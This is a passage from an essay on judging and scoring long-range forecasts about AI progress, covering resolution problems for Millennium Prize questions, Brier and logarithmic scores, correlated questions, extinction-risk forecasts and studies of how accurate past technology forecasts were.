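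Mayland based his 2% forecast mostly on the Clay Institute's rules, which include a two-year waiting period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he concluded a "yes" by 2027 would need a solution published before the end of 2025, which was only months away. Other panellists with low forecasts made the same argument, while those with high forecasts wrote more about how quickly AI was improving at mathematics. The median of 10% therefore mixes forecasts about AI with forecasts about the Clay Institute's procedures.

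### One proof, several dates

The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a statement issued the next day by Lean's community, expressing "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

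The hypothesis is proved, but this does not necessarily settle the LEAP question. The table shows how the proof fares under four possible criteria, without considering how much Claude contributed.

| Criterion | When the proof meets it | Answer for 2027 | Answer for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct proof exists | 20 November 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Experts accept that it is correct | 21 November 2026, if the Lean community's word is enough | Yes | Yes |
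| Mathematicians broadly understand and accept it | Not yet | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| The Clay Institute awards the prize | Late 2028 at the very earliest | No | Yes only if publication comes by the end of 2028 and the institute acts promptly |

The last row follows from the prize rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022). A qualifying outlet must have published the solution at least two years earlier, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The institute alone decides whether the solution has been generally accepted, and it does not have to explain its decision to the people whose work it evaluates.

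The two-year waiting period hasn't started for the Riemann proof. Alpöge released only the Lean code because he thought it would be inappropriate to post a huge document that nobody could read. The version he generated for his own amusement ran to more than 250,000 pages. He intends to write the argument up properly once he understands it better. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture was awarded more than seven years after publication. If the Riemann proof were published in 2027 and the award took as long, the prize would come in 2034.

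The prize might also go to nobody. Busan Ilbo's *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026) cites a BBC report of 2 December that the organisers were struggling to decide who should get the money. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, turned his prize down. A question about whether the institute pays out can therefore resolve "no" for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

LEAP's criteria don't mention the prize. They require credible reports from the Clay Institute that a solution "has been found", and the institute may already have issued one. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement of a formally verified proof "a moment of enormous historic significance". A lenient judge could count this as such a report, but a strict one would also consider the next sentence, where the institute says that reaching "the required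 state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous.

The choice greatly affects the forecasters' scores. A common measure, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better. For the 2027 deadline, the median expert's 10% scores 0.81 if the judge is lenient and 0.01 if the judge is strict and the institute is slow. Mayland's 2% scores 0.96 in the first case, which would make him one of the worst forecasters on the panel, and 0.0004 in the second, which would make him one of the best.

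The Riemann proof may not be the first to qualify, either. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the movement of fluids can break down. Scientific American reported that this was the second Millennium problem to be solved. The proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, but many experts had imagined the problem without one, and Scientific American expected some of them to call the solution a loophole. The Clay Institute, which wrote the problem, now has to decide whether to follow its own wording or what mathematicians thought it meant.

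### What counts as substantial help

Alpöge's account gives the five mathematicians plenty of evidence to consider. He writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches and steered the work to the right setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. For example, the argument uses a chain of operations called theta lifts, and he expects other mathematicians to be astonished that Claude suggested how long the chain should be. He also says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics the proof depends on.

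That makes "original" and "important" easy to accept. It is harder to judge whether the work "likely could not have been produced without the AI". If this means that Alpöge could not have produced it in 2026, the work almost certainly qualifies. If it means that no human could ever have produced it, hardly any proof would qualify, because mathematicians might have found the same proof given another century.

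The Navier–Stokes case is harder to judge on every count. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster insists that the key ideas came from two others, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the work of mathematicians and AI models. A panel that credits people with the original part of the work could reasonably decide that the AI's help was not substantial.

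With only five judges, the result also depends on who they are. Suppose 60% of qualified mathematicians would say the help was substantial. If the institute picked five qualified mathematicians at random, there would still be a 32% chance that most of the five would say it was not.

Other questions would exclude the Riemann proof. Metaculus (2024) asks when an AI "operating independently" will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude, so the question presumably stays open until there is another proof. The median forecast in mid-2026 was December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters. Another question, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, also requires the AI to work autonomously. It accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or an officially accepted submission to the Clay Mathematics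 Institute, which doesn't take direct submissions.

### When a share of votes became a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to use the LEAP panel as a judge, by having it vote in December 2030 on whether the slow, moderate or rapid scenario best matches what AI can do by then. Murphy and colleagues originally reported the panellists' average predictions of that vote as a "23% chance" of rapid progress and a "28% chance" of slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate.

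But a predicted share of votes can be very different from a probability. Consider three panellists:

- Ana is certain that 23% will vote for rapid, 49% for moderate and 28% for slow. She answers 23 for rapid, although she thinks it has no chance of coming first.
- Ben thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone votes for rapid, and otherwise nobody will. If he gives the average share he expects, he also answers 23.
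- Chloe is certain that rapid will narrowly win, with 40% of the votes against 35% and 25%. She answers 40, although she is sure that rapid will come first.

A forecaster who answers 23 may therefore see a 0% chance or a 23% chance, and one who answers 40 may be certain, so nobody can recover the probabilities from the answers alone. If Ben raised his chance of a unanimous vote to 51%, it also wouldn't be obvious which share he should give, because the average share would be 51 but the most likely share would be 100.

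Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum explained the error, and by early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report. The new wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended asking about votes in the first place, because it can then reward accurate answers to a question that has no objective one. (A later section covers schemes of this kind.)

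A separate complaint is that even the slow scenario was ambitious, and better wording in the report couldn't fix that. In that scenario, AI can make a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. One critic pointed out that Metaculus users, who are not pessimistic about AI, didn't expect such robots until 2032.

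A co-author of the report replied that panellists only had to say which scenario fitted best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that others had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Both complaints are reasonable because each scenario combines skills that may not arrive together. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, which already looks wrong after the Riemann proof, but the scenario also includes those robots. A panellist in 2030 might have to weigh mathematical results that exceed the slow scenario against robots that fall short of it.

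The voters may change as well. The first survey described the panel as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, while the second gave 30% and 20%. If 60% of the computer scientists and 20% of the economists voted for rapid both times, the change in membership alone would lower the overall vote for rapid by four percentage points. The institute says it will recruit or reweight a panel if the membership changes too much.

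The institute decided to have no judge for some questions. When it first asked panellists to rate AI's effect on society by 2040, it said it would never resolve the question because it is "inherently subjective". It instead offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations. The answers describe what experts believe, but nobody will be able to score them.

### Hindsight and shifting standards

A judge in 2035 will know what happened, which makes it hard to be fair about what seemed likely beforehand. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their answers. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*.

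To settle the Millennium question, the five experts must judge whether people could have found a proof without AI, which requires them to imagine that they haven't seen it. Alpöge expects others to simplify the Riemann argument massively, and soon. Once a short version exists and students find each step natural, the experts could easily conclude that mathematicians would have found it anyway. They should therefore vote early, even if the Clay Institute takes years to decide.

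Old written forecasts also help readers judge how predictable the Riemann proof was. In 2025 one specialist on the LEAP panel wrote that current AI seemed unable to do this sort of creative mathematics "at all". The Forecasting Research Institute also records that another panellist quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the prize problems.

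People also change their definition of intelligence once a machine meets it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is known for saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. If judges think like this, a question about AGI may never resolve "yes", because each success removes a skill from the definition.

But sometimes the old standard was wrong. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but could do nothing except play chess. People were right to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, even though this meant changing the standard after it had been met.

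The Clay Institute's rules already required general acceptance by mathematicians before a machine had succeeded, and the institute says it wrote them when computer checking of proofs was far less developed. Its emphasis on human understanding could look like a new demand made after that success, but it is mostly an interpretation of the existing rule, that acceptance has to come from understanding and not just from a computer check.

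Sceptics can fairly argue that mathematics is unusually easy for AI because a computer can check the answers, so the Riemann proof is weak evidence of how well AI can do work that a computer can't check. In 2025, before the proof, LEAP panellists who expected AI to solve a Millennium problem had already cited this ability to check answers as a reason for their confidence.

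## What one outcome can tell about a probability

Suppose that in 2035 every judge agrees on whether superintelligence exists. That outcome would prove a forecaster who said it definitely would exist right or wrong, but not one who gave it a 70% chance, because that forecast allows a 30% chance that it won't exist. If someone's 70% forecasts are accurate, about three in ten of the events should fail to happen. If ten independent events with 70% forecasts all happened, that would suggest the forecaster was too cautious, because accurate forecasts would have only a 3% chance of producing that result.

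### Popper and the fair coin

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientific theories differ from other claims because observations can contradict them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, a scientific theory entails predictions that might turn out false, and scientists who find them false can revise or reject the theory.

Popper recognised in the 1930s that claims about probability don't fit this account. A fair coin can land heads 20 times in a row, though the chance is only about one in a million. Any run of heads, however long, could be a lucky stretch in a longer series of tosses, so no finite number of tosses strictly contradicts the claim that the coin is fair.

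Physicists use probabilities and know when to abandon one. Popper therefore proposed, as a practical rule, treating extremely improbable results as if the theory ruled them out, provided that experimenters can reproduce them. One run of 20 heads might be luck, but if the coin lands heads 20 times in a row whenever someone tries, it isn't fair.

The rule doesn't help with a 70% forecast about 2035, because an outcome with a 30% chance is not extremely improbable and nobody can rerun the decade. We can instead measure how well the forecast did and how strongly the outcome favours it over a rival forecast.

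### Scores that reward honesty

With q for the stated probability and x for the outcome (1 or 0), the Brier score is

(q − x)²,

and the *logarithmic score* is

−ln(q) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 99% and 99.9% get almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who gives 100% to something that doesn't happen gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, and no later forecasts can make up for it.

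Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they really believe. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives a short proof for the Brier score. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right comes from luck and is the same for every forecaster. The second is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when q equals p.

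A scoring rule that looks just as sensible can fail this test. Suppose the score were the unsquared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance would expect a score of 0.42 for forecasting 70% and 0.30 for forecasting 100%. Because lower scores are better, they would benefit from pretending to be certain.

### 90% against 30%

Suppose two forecasters accept the same resolution criteria, and one gives superintelligence by 2035 a 90% chance while the other gives it 30%. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave to it.

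| | Superintelligence arrives | It doesn't arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the 90% forecast | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Brier score of the 30% forecast | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic score of the 90% forecast | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Logarithmic score of the 30% forecast | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 to 1 for the 90% forecast (90/30) | 7 to 1 for the 30% forecast (70/10) |

A reader can use the ratio to update an earlier opinion of the two forecasts. If superintelligence doesn't arrive, someone who had considered them equally credible should favour the 30% forecast by 7 to 1. Someone who had thought the 90% forecast ten times as credible should still favour it, but only by 10 to 7.

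A single outcome can also favour the worse forecast. If 30% is exactly the right probability, there is still a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives and makes the other forecaster look better. The outcome always favours whoever gave it the highest probability, whatever their reasons. If superintelligence doesn't arrive, a third person who said 1% without thinking about it would beat the careful 30% forecast by 1.4 to 1.

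One outcome can come close to refuting an extreme forecast, however. A forecaster writing for the Center for Politics recalls giving Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump's victory was five times as likely under a 90% forecast for Clinton as under that one, and 25 times as likely under a coin flip. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly thinks that results can eliminate models that gave Clinton a 99% chance, but can't distinguish between reasonable ones (*Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, 2024).

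Altman's "almost certain" is easier to test than a more cautious forecast. If he meant 95% to 99%, as American intelligence analysts do by that phrase, the absence of superintelligence in December 2035 would be 10 to 50 times as likely under a 50% forecast as under his.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues propose in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that rival schools of thought negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets" on the issues that divide them. Before either knows who will have to concede, the two forecasters in the example could agree that one outcome will count 7 to 1 in favor of one of them and the other outcome 3 to 1 in favor of the other.

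### How many questions it takes

Closer forecasts need far more evidence. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives 60% to every event in a long list, and a rival gives 50%. Each event that happens multiplies the likelihood ratio by 60/50, or 1.2, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 40/50, or 0.8. On average, the logarithm of the ratio grows by

0.6 ln(1.2) + 0.4 ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020

per question. A ratio of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of about 3, so reaching it takes roughly 150 independent questions. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of forecasts.

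| Correct forecast | Rival forecast | Independent questions needed for 20 to 1, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 4 |
| 70% | 50% | 36 |
| 60% | 50% | 150 |
| 55% | 50% | 600 |

These are averages, and actual results can easily differ from them by luck. After 150 questions, the 60% forecaster has only about an even chance of having reached 20 to 1, and about a one in ten chance of being behind. A 95% chance of reaching 20 to 1 would take roughly 500 questions.

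Simulations with more varied questions produce similar results. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a Metaculus researcher compared a perfect forecaster with one whose probabilities were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The worse forecaster still won about 24% of contests with 50 questions. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

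Identifying the best forecaster in a large group is even harder. Aldous simulated a tournament of 100 questions with 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate never won. The best contestants gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate contestants' probabilities varied more, and a few scored better because they happened to err toward what actually occurred.

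The effect depends on the assumptions. It weakened when even the best contestants made sizeable errors, and Aldous points out that real forecasters tend to err in the same direction because they see the same evidence. But hundreds of people have made public predictions about AI in 2035, and newspapers will presumably celebrate whoever came closest, even though that person may mostly have been lucky.

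### Why fifty questions can count as three

All these figures assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI in 2035 mostly aren't. One general improvement in AI models could raise their scores in law, medicine and programming together, while a war that cut off the supply of chips could delay progress in all three. A forecaster who is too optimistic about AI will probably be wrong about many of these questions at once.

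American elections have the same problem. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, consider a forecaster who predicts n states in one election. If r is the correlation between the forecaster's successes in any two states, and σ² is the variance of a single result, the variance of the measured accuracy is

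σ²(1 − r)/n + σ²r.

Adding states shrinks the first term but does nothing to the second. With independent results the variance would be σ²/n, so n correlated questions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For 50 questions with an average correlation of 0.3, this gives 50/15.7, or about three. A thousand questions would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3. Nobody knows the real correlation for questions about AI, but even at 0.1 the fifty questions would count as only eight or nine.

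Treating correlated events as independent makes weak evidence look overwhelming. Suppose one forecaster gave each of fifty events a 60% chance, another gave each 50%, and all fifty happen. If the events are independent, the evidence favours the first forecaster by about 9,000 to 1. If they are so correlated that they count as only three independent events, the ratio is less than 2 to 1.

A set of questions about 2035 could therefore perhaps separate people who think AI will transform nearly everything from people who think it probably won't, since telling 90% from 30% takes only three or four independent questions. It could not separate 60% from 50%, because that would require an average correlation between questions below 0.7%, however many questions anyone asked.

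Agreement among forecasters has a similar weakness. Sarma and colleagues note that AI laboratories and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated too. Agreement among fifty forecasters who read the same blogs is weaker evidence than agreement among fifty who formed their opinions independently.

Repeating a forecasting exercise in separate periods helps more than adding questions to a single period, but it is slow. Grimmer and colleagues treated one 2020 election model as the truth and simulated how long it would take to show that it beat a model from The Economist. With state-level Brier scores, this took 21 elections, or 84 years, even though each election supplied 51 results.

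### Margins and baselines

Grimmer and colleagues calculated that a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone flipping a coin. Gelman agrees with them that nobody can rank the reasonable election models, but he objects that this calculation ignores the models' predictions of the margin of victory. If a model gets the margin right to within a couple of points, it takes far fewer elections to show that the model is better than a coin flip.

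The same applies to AI. An earlier example defined superintelligence as beating leading specialists in at least 18 of 20 fields. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to win in about 18 fields and gives a 60% chance that it wins in 18 or more, while another expects about 8 and gives a 5% chance. AI then wins in 17. If the forecasts are scored only on whether AI reached 18, the outcome favours the second forecaster by 95 to 40, or about 2.4 to 1, though the first forecaster's estimate was far closer. If both had given a probability for each possible number of fields, and the first had given a 12% chance of exactly 17 and the second 1%, the outcome would favour the first by 12 to 1.

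A forecaster's score also needs to be compared with that of a simple rule. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is easy to beat when most of the events are unlikely. A forecaster who gives 5% to each of 20 dramatic events, none of which happens, scores 0.0025. That is a hundredth of the score from always saying 50%, but always saying 2% would have done even better, with a score of 0.0004.

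A better baseline is often the *base rate*, meaning how often such events have happened before. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for turning an annual chance f into the chance of at least one event in T years, if the years are independent:

1 − (1 − f)^T.

Mathematicians solved one Millennium Prize Problem in the prize's first 25 years, or 4% a year. A simple rule that projects this rate forward gives an 18% chance of another solution within five years. The median LEAP expert's forecast for AI by 2030 was 20%. If that question resolves "yes", the expert scores 0.64 and the rule 0.66. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because the rule counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Still, those scores would be weak evidence that knowing about AI had helped much.

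Whether a forecaster looks skilful can depend on the baseline used for comparison. "Nothing much changes" and "the current trend continues" are both simple baselines, but they give very different forecasts for AI. Someone has to choose the baseline before the results are in.

### Forecasts that nobody would be left to score

Some people forecast the chance that AI will cause human extinction. If it does, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, so every scored forecast will have the outcome "no". The Brier score for that outcome is q², the square of the forecast probability. Forecasters then get the best score by saying 0%, whatever they believe, so the scoring rule is no longer proper.

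Humanity's survival to 2035 would also be very weak evidence. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by then and another gives 0.1%. Survival would favour the second estimate by 99.9/90, or 1.11 to 1. Some philosophers would say it is no evidence at all, arguing that anyone checking the result was bound to find that humanity had survived.

Forecasters can be scored normally on disasters that leave survivors. But a good record on these smaller disasters would be evidence that their extinction forecasts are reliable only if the same skill applied to both.

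### Are probabilities of AI catastrophe too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction. In July 2024 they argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail for this risk.

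The usual way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows how likely it is that someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

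A forecaster can also rely on a tested theory. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns are technological and political.

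That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. Participants in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero.

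Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record may not justify trusting one group's forecasts of extinction over another's, because skill at ordinary forecasts may not carry over. Nobody, they say, would believe that aliens were about to land because a successful election forecaster predicted it. They also argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster tends to exaggerate small risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

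Those figures are much too high because they are for two forecasters who answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough with either score. About 1,000 are enough if every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%. An insurer might well have 1,000 such cases, but nobody has 1,000 comparable questions about AI catastrophes.

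A single outcome gives little evidence about which of two low probabilities is more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. If nothing happens in one case, that favours the second forecaster by only 1.01 to 1. It would take about 300 independent cases in which nothing happened to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1.

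Another of their arguments is weaker. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a forecast of zero is unlimited if the event happens, so they think an unsure forecaster has an incentive to report the high end of the range. But under a proper score, forecasters expect to do best by reporting the average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% should say about 5%, which doesn't exaggerate the risk because it is that person's overall probability of the event. And since nobody would score a forecast of extinction that came true, the incentive is actually to go too low.

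### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the host of the podcast Doom Debates defends the probabilities themselves. He accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and doesn't need a reference class. This criticism misses most of their argument, because they largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and object only to governments relying on those probabilities to restrict what people may do.

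In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus makes the more practical argument that probabilities let people see who is consistently accurate about AI progress, and that they can complement scenarios and qualitative predictions. The arithmetic supports this for AI milestones, where many questions come due regularly, but it doesn't justify the same trust in forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of milestones.

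A reader of the essay asked in a comment whether uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development would increase it, as they say it probably would. They answer part of this in a footnote by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, which is a political principle that no score can confirm or refute.

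Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, but not to plan around one precise number. Defence planners already prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Very uncertain probabilities can still settle some decisions. A safeguard that is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 0.1% makes sense to both the median superforecaster, who estimates the risk at 0.38%, and the median AI expert, who estimates it at 3%. A more expensive safeguard that is worthwhile only above 1% would make sense only to the expert. Waiting for the outcome wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because even humanity reaching 2100 safely would favour the lower estimate by only 1.03 to 1.

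## How accurate past long-range forecasts have been

One outcome rarely shows whether a forecaster is any good, so the evidence about ten-year forecasts has to come from large collections of old ones. Luke Muehlhauser searched for such collections for his Open Philanthropy review, but found no study that covered many varied forecasts made at least ten years ahead and avoided a list of common flaws.

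Vague wording, lost data and missing probabilities explain part of this. Hardly any exercise had a baseline, so nobody could tell whether its forecasts had been difficult. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard. Even for the most prominent exercises, Muehlhauser found no sign that the people who ran or paid for them had ever checked whether the forecasts were right. Where one method beat another, researchers usually couldn't say why, because they hadn't assigned forecasters to methods at random. And skill at predicting which party will control a parliament, for example, may not carry over to other subjects.

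A popular argument against long-range forecasting also has little evidence behind it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has written that expert accuracy in his first large study "declined toward chance five years out", but Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found only a modest decline. Experts' forecasts captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes when they looked one or two years ahead, and about 13% when they looked mostly three to five years ahead. In a later tournament, superforecasters still did much better than chance a year before questions closed, while ordinary forecasters did not. That is encouraging, but those forecasts looked only one year ahead, not ten.

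### Nuclear weapons and national borders

In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock also asked forecasters some questions with deadlines of 5, 10 and 25 years. He and his colleagues scored the answers after the last deadlines passed in 2022. This is probably the best test of long-range forecasting so far, because the forecasters gave probabilities and the questions mostly had clear answers.

The samples were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 13 had worked on nuclear weapons or their spread. Of the 34, 11 had written about nuclear weapons and nine about border disputes or secession. Each person estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would move through secession, war or negotiation. Participants spent only about a minute on each country.

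The researchers compared the forecasts with two simple rules. The "no change" rule gives every event a 0% chance. The base-rate rule gives every event a probability equal to how often such events happened over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows the average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Nuclear, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Borders, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
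|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Base rate, known in hindsight | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| "No change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Across all three horizons, the nuclear experts averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. When the experts put the chance of a declaration above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Over 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that didn't.

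On borders, the experts averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both groups beat the simple rules, but specialist knowledge did not improve accuracy. A possible explanation is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has fewer durable rules about when countries break up.

The nuclear result depends on very few events, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their status. The researchers counted each survey year and horizon separately, which gave them 126 outcomes, ten of them positive. Seven of those ten came from the tests India and Pakistan carried out within weeks of each other in 1998. The statistical test treats all 126 outcomes as independent, so it overstates how certain the experts' lead is. Judging by the averages in the study, roughly half of that lead at the 25-year horizon comes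 from those three countries.

The experts also scored better on nuclear war, but a single use of a nuclear weapon could have reversed that. In 1997 they gave a 5% chance that someone would use one in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did. If someone had, the experts' 10- and 25-year forecasts would have had a worse average score (0.85) than the others' (0.73).

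Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. They wanted variables that have known causes and change in fewer than a quarter of cases over 25 years. For such variables, "no change" is a decent forecast, and it is reasonable to assume a steady annual risk of change. Neither approach works for AI. METR's time horizons have been doubling every few months, so a forecast of "no change" made in 2023 was soon badly wrong, and there is no long record of comparable machines from which to calculate an annual risk. Tetlock and colleagues also expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of change is unstable.

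Their study may be a better guide to the slower parts of the AI question, such as whether a licensing rule that protects doctors or lawyers in 2026 will still exist in 2035.

### Reviews of technology forecasts

Reviews of old technology forecasts are closer to AI in subject but weaker in method. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used numerical data rather than opinion and when they covered shorter horizons. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than other technology forecasts, though the researchers couldn't explain why. They also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods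 are best at predicting when.

That project checked 310 forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a 2012 follow-up collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them. Short-term and numerical-trend forecasts were again the most accurate.

Muehlhauser then commissioned a study of forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) collected 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435 of them. A forecast counted as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. About 35% succeeded. The rate was 48% for forecasts based on numerical trends and 16% for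 those based on expert opinion. It was 41% for forecasts about population, 37% for technology and 18% for the economy.

The data don't show that expert opinion beat random guessing, although Mullins concluded that every method did. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time after outliers were removed, compared with an estimated 21% for random guesses. Mullins tested only whether each method did significantly worse than guessing, and the finding that expert opinion did not isn't evidence that it did better.

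The comparison between methods is also unreliable. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report. Almost all the trend forecasts came from three reports, whose success rates were 68%, 43% and 20%. Success rates varied more between reports that used the same method than between the methods themselves.

Mullins contradicts Fye and colleagues on two points. First, success hardly varied with the horizon, at 34% for ten years and 36% for more than 20. The scoring rule helped the longer forecasts, though, since a 30-year forecast could miss by nine years and still count as a success. Second, only about a third of the events experts predicted had happened at all, compared with two thirds for trend forecasts. Because of the single RAND report, this doesn't refute the earlier finding that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen and data is better for predicting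 when, but it makes that rule much less reliable.

Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study he commissioned. His main complaint is that Mullins counted forecasts as wrong if they came true too early, as with the 1975 forecast about deep-space antennas. Another forecast, made in 1978, was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be in registered employment in 1990. The actual figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but Mullins counted the forecast as wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985.

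In a famous 1967 list, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that fewer than half had come true by the end of the century. Eight experts had graded each forecast on a five-point scale, as Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. American intelligence analysts now use "very likely" for 80% to 95%. If Kahn and Wiener meant anything similar, they were far too confident.

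Their forecasts about computers and communications were about 80% correct, however. People who predicted thinking machines did much worse.

### Simon and Newell's predictions for 1968

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years in their 1958 paper *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

| Prediction | By 1968 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | No. The best program played like an amateur | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
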